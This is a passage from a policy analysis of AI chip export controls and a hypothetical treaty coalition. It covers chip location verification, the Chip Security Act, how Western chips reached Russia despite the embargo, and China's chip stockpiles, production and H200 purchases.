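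With a central registry of chips and their owners, like the one Belfield proposed, officials could pick chips at random and ask the owners to send them to an American embassy or another approved office within a day or two. The burden on owners would be small, since operators already replace some chips because of faults (about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors). The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

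The number of requests depends on how large a leak the officials want to find. If a fraction f of a company's chips is missing, the chance that n random requests all pick chips that are still there is about:

(1 − f)^n

About 37 percent of Megaspeed's imported chips had not been located. If all of those were gone, ten requests would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But if only 350 of the company's 136,000 chips were gone, or one in 390, officials would need about 1,160 requests for a 95 percent chance. Random returns therefore work well for catching a company that diverts chips in bulk, but poorly for one that supplies a small haven.

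Sellers could also check their customers more thoroughly before a sale, using software that searches company records for hidden owners. Such a check might have flagged Megaspeed, which had changed owners days before Nvidia certified it. After the sale, auditors could examine how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits only moderately effective, but no other method on their list could detect a large training run on chips that never moved.

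The Bureau of Industry and Security could not do all this itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice its 2025 budget, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They would let private auditors do much of the checking, although the United States has no system for accrediting them yet.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

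Some checks would use the chip itself to estimate its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. It cannot be in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is about twice that far.

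The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

Checking a chip's location by timing its responses to a server has several weaknesses for a treaty. A chip can respond only when it is installed and connected to a network, so the check is of little use during shipping and storage. A skilled adversary may be able to distort the timing or compromise a server. Because delays measure distance from a server, they might not distinguish a haven from a neighboring member country. Scher and colleagues add that existing chips lack the tracking software, their owners could refuse to install it, and current chips probably could not resist tampering by a government.

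If a registered chip stops responding to checks, officials know which owner to question but not where the chip went. The checks also don't stop the chip from working.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced American chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, according to Faisal, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by December 4.

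The June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion to "destinations of concern". The mechanism could be a location check, a regular on-site audit or a company's certification that its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so the act could lead to anything from automatic monitoring to additional paperwork.

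The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, objects that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

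Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill provides for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, although no law yet requires Nvidia to do this. The software could have helped find Megaspeed's missing chips. But a treaty coalition could not leave such a system to one company, because buyers would also need to trust the system and inspectors from other member governments would want the same data.

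## Russia: a country cut off from chips since 2022

Russia has faced a much broader embargo than China since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It has money, engineers and neighbors that still trade with it, but it cannot make advanced chips itself. In late 2026 it was still getting Western chips for its weapons, but very few servers for training AI.

### Who joined the embargo

The United States imposed its controls on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. They required sellers to get a license to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of the American control list, which run from electronics and computers to ships and aircraft (Vedder Price, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also added two foreign direct product rules for Russia, one of which covers foreign-made goods bound for any buyer in the country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).

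*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, lists 12 members of the coalition: the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Singapore. The coalition includes all five supplier states in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, since the Netherlands belongs to the EU. China, Hong Kong, India, Turkey and the UAE did not join. The embargo is therefore a fairly good test of what the five suppliers can do without help from China and several trading hubs.

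### Supply through Hong Kong and Turkey

The coalition keeps a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from integrated circuits to machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock used its trading partners' records. They found that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and stayed low for a long time, although the war had increased its need for them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 percent to roughly 75 percent or more. Taiwan and South Korea, two of the most important chip suppliers, took about a year to stop, reporting substantial sales until early 2023.

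Chinese factories could not replace all the chips the coalition had sold to Russia. Traders in Hong Kong took over the coalition's sales of processors and some other chips, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of these chips still come from coalition companies. An earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis cites a tenfold increase in exports of American chips from Hong Kong and mainland China to Russia between 2021 and 2022, to about $570 million.

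Some goods also reached Russia through coalition countries. Reuters found in Russian customs records that at least $2.6 billion of computer parts and electronics entered the country between April and October 2022. According to The Moscow Times (2024), some of these goods came through Estonia, an EU member, and American companies such as Intel and AMD made at least $777 million of them. Both companies said they had not shipped anything to Russia.

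Russia pays more for these goods, but estimates of how much vary widely. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that by 2025 China charged Russian buyers about 300 percent more than its other customers for goods on the list. Fortune's *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (2025) puts the markup at nearly 90 percent for sanctioned Chinese goods and only 9 percent for goods from other countries. A study by the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, summarized by The Moscow Times (2026), found that Turkish sellers charged Russians 25 to 55 percent extra.

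Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on method. The Chinese markup was also smallest in the two tiers of the list that include integrated circuits and wireless equipment. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war.

Higher prices alone would not stop an AI haven. Even at four times the price Scher and colleagues used, the 35,000 H100s needed for a twelve-week training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $4.4 billion, which a rich state could afford.

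### H100 servers from an Indian drug company

The best-documented supply of AI servers to Russia came through India. Bloomberg found in trade data that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* reports that 998 of them contained H100s, according to their specifications. Tom's Hardware names the buyers as two Russian companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC, and notes that the shipments were legal under Indian trade rules.

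This server model holds eight accelerators, so the 998 servers probably contained about 8,000 H100s. TechSpot reports an average price of $260,000 per server, or $32,500 per chip including the rest of the server. Scher and colleagues' price is equivalent to about $31,000 per chip. The recorded price therefore included almost no premium, although the final users may have paid more.

CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), citing the Russian firm Kodik, reports that unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery times rose from two months to six. The 2024 figure is plausible, since one Indian company sent more than a thousand servers to Russia in five months.

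The embargo may not explain the whole fall. Russia's government allows "parallel imports", Western goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's permission. These fell by nearly half in 2025, which The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) attributes to tighter government controls and disruption at the borders. But imports of AI servers fell far more than those of other goods, so Western pressure on sellers and middlemen probably had an effect.

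Some newer chips may still reach Russia. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertised a server that supports up to 20 of Nvidia's H200s, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. The server's data sheet does not show how many H200s the company could obtain.

As India's case shows, a country can weaken a treaty coalition's chip controls even if it has no wish to become a haven for forbidden AI projects. India hosted no such project, but its companies could buy H100s and its law let them sell the chips to Russia. A coalition that left such countries outside the treaty would have to restrict their chip purchases or persuade them to control re-exports.

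### Chips for weapons and chips for training

Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons, but this doesn't necessarily mean the embargo has failed. A missile needs only a few chips, and most are ordinary ones also used in cars and household appliances. Weapons factories can buy them in small lots from many dealers, and it doesn't matter if some shipments never arrive.

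StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, found customs records showing that more than 7,600 shipments of parts made by the Swiss company STMicroelectronics reached Russia through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. The shipments were worth $80.2 million in total, or about $10,500 each, and no customs service could reliably stop shipments that small. The company had made most of the parts in Malaysia, China and Morocco, so European authorities had more trouble tracing them.

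A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of recent accelerators in one place. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in twelve weeks, Russia would need four times as many servers as Shreya sent, or about 4,400 of the same type.

The table shows how long several groups of chips would take if each worked as a single cluster. The first row assumes 50 servers with eight H100s each.

| Chips | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
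|---|---|---|---|
| A year of imports at the 2026 rate | 400 | 10 to 11 weeks | 20 years |
| Shreya's confirmed H100 servers | 8,000 | Under 4 days | 1 year |
| One supercomputer in an earlier Russian plan | 10,000 to 15,000 | 2 to 3 days | 6 to 10 months |
| xAI's Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |

The embargo has kept Russia far from having enough chips for the larger run, but not for the smaller one. The few servers that arrived in 2026 might alone be enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling, and Russia also has chips it bought earlier. A coalition could not rely on a similar embargo to enforce such a low limit.

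### What Sber and Yandex can train

Russia's two main AI developers are Sber (Sberbank), a state-owned bank, and Yandex, a search and technology company. Neither reveals how many accelerators it has. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russian companies' data centers as confidential. It also reports that Russia built its AI training supercomputers before the war, with older Nvidia chips, and that sanctions have halted imports of the American chips Russia needs. The Indian shipments show that imports did not stop entirely, but those servers may have gone to several owners or to uses other than training.

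Russia's known supercomputers, planned and built, are small by American standards. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Moscow State University's MSU-270 has only around 100 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. By comparison, State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 and two Meta clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Shreya's confirmed H100s would make up about a third of one Meta cluster.

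Russia's gap in models looks narrower than its gap in chips. Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, said in an interview in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones (Feshchuk (2026), *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). Sber's chief executive, German Gref, also put the lag behind China at six months and feared that it would last. The Jamestown Foundation estimated in January that Russia was three to five years behind both China and the United States.

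Sber has an interest in making its models look competitive, and its estimate may also measure how quickly Russians can adopt foreign work. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* lists models from Sber, Yandex and three other companies, and finds that most Russian models rely heavily on Chinese ones. A company that adapts a published Chinese model gets most of that model's abilities without paying for the original training run.

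Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes the models' appeal to their low cost and the ability to run them on Russian machines. A chip embargo cannot stop anyone from downloading a model, so a treaty coalition would also have to control the publication of models it considered dangerous.

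### How much of the gap the embargo explains

Frolov called limited access to advanced chips the main reason for Russia's lag. Gref gave a similar explanation at a Sber conference in September, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. He said the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments at once, which takes a lot of computing power. Both men know the problem well, but blaming American policy also lets them avoid blaming their own government or company.

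Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts more weight on Russian institutions. He argues that weak property rights and courts that depend on the government discourage investors, and that research spending as a share of the economy has barely changed since 2010. The war and the emigration of specialists widened the gap. He contrasts this with Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

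Nebius is good evidence that people who built Yandex can succeed abroad, but its success could be due to better institutions, access to chips, or both. Moving to the Netherlands gave the company better courts and also let it buy from Nvidia.

Russia's chip industry was also weak before the embargo. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* estimates that the industry's collapse along with the Soviet Union left Russia 10 to 15 years behind the West. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Russia hopes to master the 28-nanometer process by 2030, almost two decades after foreign factories did. The embargo is more effective because Russia has no factories that could replace the missing imports.

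Power is another limit. Vladimir Putin said in November 2026 that electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technology race. In October, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centers with roughly 11 percent of the country's data center capacity, and full repairs could take six months (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes*, 2026).

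Without an embargo, Russia would probably have more and larger clusters, since Sber and Yandex had the money and the motive to buy chips after 2022. It probably still would not have led the field, because most countries that can import accelerators freely have not trained a frontier model. The Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026) compares Russia with Singapore and Japan, which faced no embargo, by the number of AI clusters that each country's cloud companies operate. But it counts clusters, not the chips in them, so it may miss much of the embargo's damage.

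### Less capability, but no change of policy

The coalition designed its controls to make it harder for Russia to fight in Ukraine and rebuild its army afterwards. The controls have made many imports scarcer and more expensive, but Russia was still fighting in November 2026. The chip controls were part of much wider sanctions on finance, energy and trade, and those did not get Russia to stop fighting either.

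The coalition also never offered Russia accelerators in return for limits on AI, whereas the United States offered them to the UAE on other conditions. The case is therefore evidence about denial, not conditional access. It suggests that suppliers can keep a hostile state from building a very large cluster for several years, but it gives no reason to think that the state would then sign a treaty or admit inspectors. Putin has instead called for "sovereign" AI infrastructure and standards.

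### Chinese accelerators and data centers abroad

The embargo was still in force in late November 2026, and Russia was looking for ways around it. The most obvious was to buy Chinese accelerators. Gref visited China in May to discuss access to China's best chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. China may want to keep the chips for its own developers. In other trade, it has also treated Russia more as a customer than as an ally. The Moscow Times quotes a source close to the Russian government who complained that Chinese pricing was sometimes "outright robbery".

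Russia has nevertheless continued preparing to use foreign AI chips. In August, CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026) reported that the Russian group Rubytech had tested Russian language models on Chinese processors. According to Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026), complete systems with Chinese chips would reach the market in 2027 at the earliest and would not yet replace Nvidia's on a large scale. In October, a government working group proposed letting state systems and critical infrastructure use foreign AI processors because Russia had none of its own, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

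Russian companies could also use chips in another country. After the drone strikes, Putin signed a decree that lets them use foreign data centers if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is a likely host. Its president told Putin in November that Sber and Yandex were welcome there. A month earlier, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If each server holds eight chips, all 300 would have the computing power of roughly 5,500 H100s and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a week.

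Freedom Holding's founder has cut his business ties with Russia, and neither Sber nor Yandex has announced plans to move work abroad. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips also covers Russian customers, so a Kazakh data center would need a license to rent them enough chips for a frontier training run, though not for a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling.

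## China: stockpiles, older chips and home production

Russia turned to Huawei because China is the only country outside the American-led embargo that makes AI chips in large numbers. An AI haven would probably do the same. China has itself faced American chip controls since 2022, and its response is the best evidence of how long a chip chokepoint can last.

China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought in 660,000, about a third of the total. Chinese companies bought the rest legally or got them from Chinese designers.

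### Chips bought before each rule took effect

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the H100's processor, slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the H800. The United States dropped the connection test a year later, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip to fit the new rule.

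| Chip | Compared with an H100 | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About a third of the speed | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | Like the A100, with slower connections | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | Same speed at 16-bit precision, with slower connections | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15 percent of the speed, with fast memory | Early 2024 to April 2025 |
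| H200 | Same speed, with more and faster memory | Never, though Washington began granting licenses in December 2025 |

Chinese companies stocked up before each tightening of export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected stricter rules. Factories did the same with chipmaking equipment. Park notes that equipment exports to China surged before the United States persuaded Japan to restrict them in 2023.

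A treaty would give buyers even more warning, because governments would negotiate it in public and then take months or years to ratify it. The Montreal Protocol's members announced their export ban years ahead, but the warning did little to weaken the ban because buyers use up CFCs. Buyers who stockpiled chips would still have them when a ban began. A coalition would therefore need to restrict sales to likely non-members while it was still negotiating.

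### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Huawei got a large part of its stock from Taiwan, after TSMC had officially stopped supplying it. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor's circuits. TSMC cut Sophgo off in October 2024, after analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei product. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

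Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so two million would make a million accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster combines 384 910Cs and has the computing power of roughly 300 H100s. At that rate, a million 910Cs would equal about 780,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggling into China.

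The real number is probably lower, since some dies are faulty and each accelerator also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. But one customer with a false story was enough to cause this leak, and customs officers had little chance of catching it because the goods were not yet AI chips. According to McGuire, the November 2026 rule restored restrictions that the Biden administration had introduced but the United States had not been fully enforcing. They were meant to keep Chinese shell companies from making AI chips at TSMC and Samsung.

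### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 older chips

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report gives the cluster as 2,048 H800s and the training time as 2.79 million chip-hours:

2,790,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,360 hours, or 57 days

This leaves out earlier experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If V3's training accounted for most of that, each H800 performed a little under 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, close to what a well-run H100 achieves.

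The slower connections had very little effect on DeepSeek. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data traveled between them, and they did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. The 2022 rule restricted connection speed, which good engineers could work around. The H20's low computing speed is harder to work around, because a chip that performs a seventh as many operations per second needs about seven times as long to do the same work.

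A haven with the same 2,048 chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in two weeks, but would need four years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Even older chips would work. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. That cluster is about as fast as 3,200 H100s and could reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. Commercial owners eventually replace such chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A government that wanted one forbidden model would care much less about its electricity bill and could buy the discarded chips.

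### How better methods stretch an old stock

If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold in both 2025 and 2026, as the estimates from Scher and colleagues and Vladimir Nesov suggest, DeepSeek's cluster could do nine times as much with two months of work at the end of 2026 as it could two years earlier:

| Date | FLOP performed in 57 days | Equivalent with the methods of late 2024 |
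|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| December 2026 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Owners of small stocks, such as a haven with a few hundred chips, may gain less than threefold a year from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tested improvements individually. It attributed most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed.

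Chatham House cites DeepSeek as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, since its developers built a strong model cheaply through better use of memory and synthetic training data. This is a fair criticism of a policy meant to keep China behind, but DeepSeek still needed 2,048 American chips, bought while they were legal. Its success is better evidence of what a country can do with chips it already has than of what it could do without them.

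### What Chinese factories can make

A stockpile doesn't grow by itself, so the next question for a coalition is how many accelerators China can add each year.

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia's ability to compete there is limited, however, because Washington blocks its best chips and Beijing has restricted imports of the next best. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives a projection that Huawei will have about 60 percent of the Chinese market by the end of 2026.

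Smaller firms are growing too. Hart reports that Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000 percent in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia earned 13 times as much in one quarter from licensed sales of an older generation of chips to China.

Huawei does not publish its output. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Those 600,000 chips would equal about 470,000 H100s in raw speed. Hart rates the 910C a little lower, at 60 to 70 percent of an H100 for running language models. In the 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips can use, the 910C is only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300.

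Lithography machines are the main constraint on Chinese chip factories. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses an older type called immersion deep ultraviolet. To print patterns finer than these machines can produce in one exposure, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, and each extra step takes time and can cause defects.

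Defects lower the yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for the 910C was close to 40 percent and that Huawei was aiming for 60. Suppose a wafer, the disc on which a factory makes chips, holds 80 dies:

At 40 percent: 80 × 0.4 = 32 working dies, or 16 accelerators

At 60 percent: 80 × 0.6 = 48 working dies, or 24 accelerators

Reaching the target would raise output by half without any new machines. An embargo on equipment cannot prevent this kind of growth, but the growth stops once yields are high.

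*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip, intended partly for training, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. Huawei says each 960 chip is about twice as powerful as its predecessor. This need not double the computing power China produces, because if a new chip uses twice as much silicon, a factory can make only half as many. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted its supply could not keep up with demand.

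### The MATCH Act and chipmaking machines

Congress may soon restrict the machines that SMIC relies on. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban the export of all ASML immersion machines to China, according to McGuire. These are the most sophisticated ASML machines that China can still buy. Faisal reports that the act would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

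The bill also covers servicing. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, and the negotiated text would instead require them to get American permission. Lithography machines need spare parts and trained engineers for as long as they run, so their maker, unlike a chip seller, keeps some leverage over the buyer for years after delivery.

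The Netherlands objects to an American law controlling what a Dutch company such as ASML may sell. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its 2026 revenue in China. Two of its main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

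The MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act are to go into the same defense bill as the Chip Security Act, and McGuire expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year. Even so, the Dutch dispute is a warning for a treaty coalition, because an ally that the United States forces to cooperate has a reason to look for exceptions. The coalition would need that ally's help for much longer than 150 days.

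### Chinese accelerators in other countries

China has exported few accelerators so far. Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, then withdrew the statement after it drew attention in Washington.

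Even the small Malaysian order would have mattered under a low ceiling. If all 3,000 chips were 910Cs, they would be about as fast as 2,300 H100s and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks.

China exports few accelerators mainly because its own developers want more than Huawei can make. This constraint would weaken as output grew. The government could also decide at any time that supplying a foreign customer was worth more politically than supplying a domestic one.

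### When a haven could buy a frontier cluster from China

Chip leverage lasts until a supplier outside the coalition can sell a haven one frontier cluster. After that, the coalition can still make the haven pay more or wait longer, but it can no longer prevent a frontier training run by refusing to supply chips.

The date depends on four numbers: the H100-equivalents the haven needs (N), the outside supplier's yearly output (Q), the share of that output it would sell to one foreign buyer (s), and the factor by which output grows each year (g):

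Years left = log(N ÷ (s × Q)) ÷ log(g)

Take a cluster that can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in twelve weeks, which means 35,000 H100s. Suppose China makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, doubles its output every year and will sell 2 percent of it to a single haven:

log(35,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(2) ≈ 1.8 years

China could then supply the cluster from its 2028 output. The table compares this with other definitions of a frontier cluster, on two assumptions. The first is that better methods cut the computing needed for a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.0 by two-thirds each year, starting from Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is that the largest training runs grow from the same starting point by a factor of 2.5 each year, matching the growth in the world's additions of AI computing capacity.

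| Year | Chinese output | 2 percent of it | Needed for 10^26 FLOP | Needed to match Fable 5.0 | Needed for that year's largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| 2027 | 1 million | 20,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 260,000 |
| 2028 | 2 million | 40,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 | 660,000 |
| 2029 | 4 million | 80,000 | 35,000 | 4,000 | 1.6 million |

If the coalition only wants to keep havens behind the leaders, it faces no time limit in this example, because the largest training runs grow faster than Chinese chip output. If it wants to prevent a fixed amount of training, or a fixed level of ability, it has until 2028. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 350 H100s, the time limit has already passed, because China could supply that many chips today.

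These dates depend on the assumptions. If the MATCH Act slowed the growth of Chinese output from 2 times a year to 1.5 times, China would not reach 35,000 spare chips until 2030, a valuable delay of two years. But the share China is willing to sell matters more than the growth rate. If it sold 7 percent of its output, it could already have supplied the whole cluster in 2026. It could also sell older chips from its stock, and 35,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 2 percent of that stock.

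A coalition that left China outside would depend on Chinese restraint, and equipment controls could only postpone the problem. If China joined, the coalition's leverage would last until another country could build advanced chip factories, and that country would need machines from ASML and other suppliers in member states.

### H200 sales as a test of American resolve

Leverage also depends on whether suppliers will keep refusing profitable sales. The H200 is the clearest test, because the United States refused nearly all sales of the chip to China, then allowed hundreds of thousands to be sold there.

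After meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the bureau's conditions: the sales could not reduce supply to American customers, buyers needed screening procedures, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The chips were routed from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff. None of these published conditions limited which models China could train.

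Records released by a House committee show what the bureau approved, and press reports show how little reached the mainland.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies' applications to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| Approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, for Nvidia and AMD chips | More than 879,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

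The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Kessler had pushed his staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

Beijing then held most of the chips back. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought in July that the government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of the chips allowed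 under its American license outside the mainland.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. At about $31,000 each, that is fewer than 80,000 chips. So either most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were sold earlier or had not yet been paid for, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

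If the number is right, the stored chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days once someone installed and connected them. They are a short truck journey from mainland China, and Hong Kong's traders already supply Russia. Neither the halt in shipments nor a future American ban would bring the chips back.

The most worrying part for a coalition is that the United States dropped its refusal to sell in exchange for just a tariff and some paperwork. China's government chose to keep the sales small. An AI haven with money could reasonably hope for a similar reversal.

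Congress wants to make such changes harder. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Sales of other advanced chips, including the H200, would remain possible, but Congress would have 30 days to block the licenses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

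The president still has his own views. According to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026), Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November and returned before the end of the month after Trump vouched for him. A ban in law would reassure allies more than a policy that depends on the president's relations with a supplier.

### China's rare-earth controls

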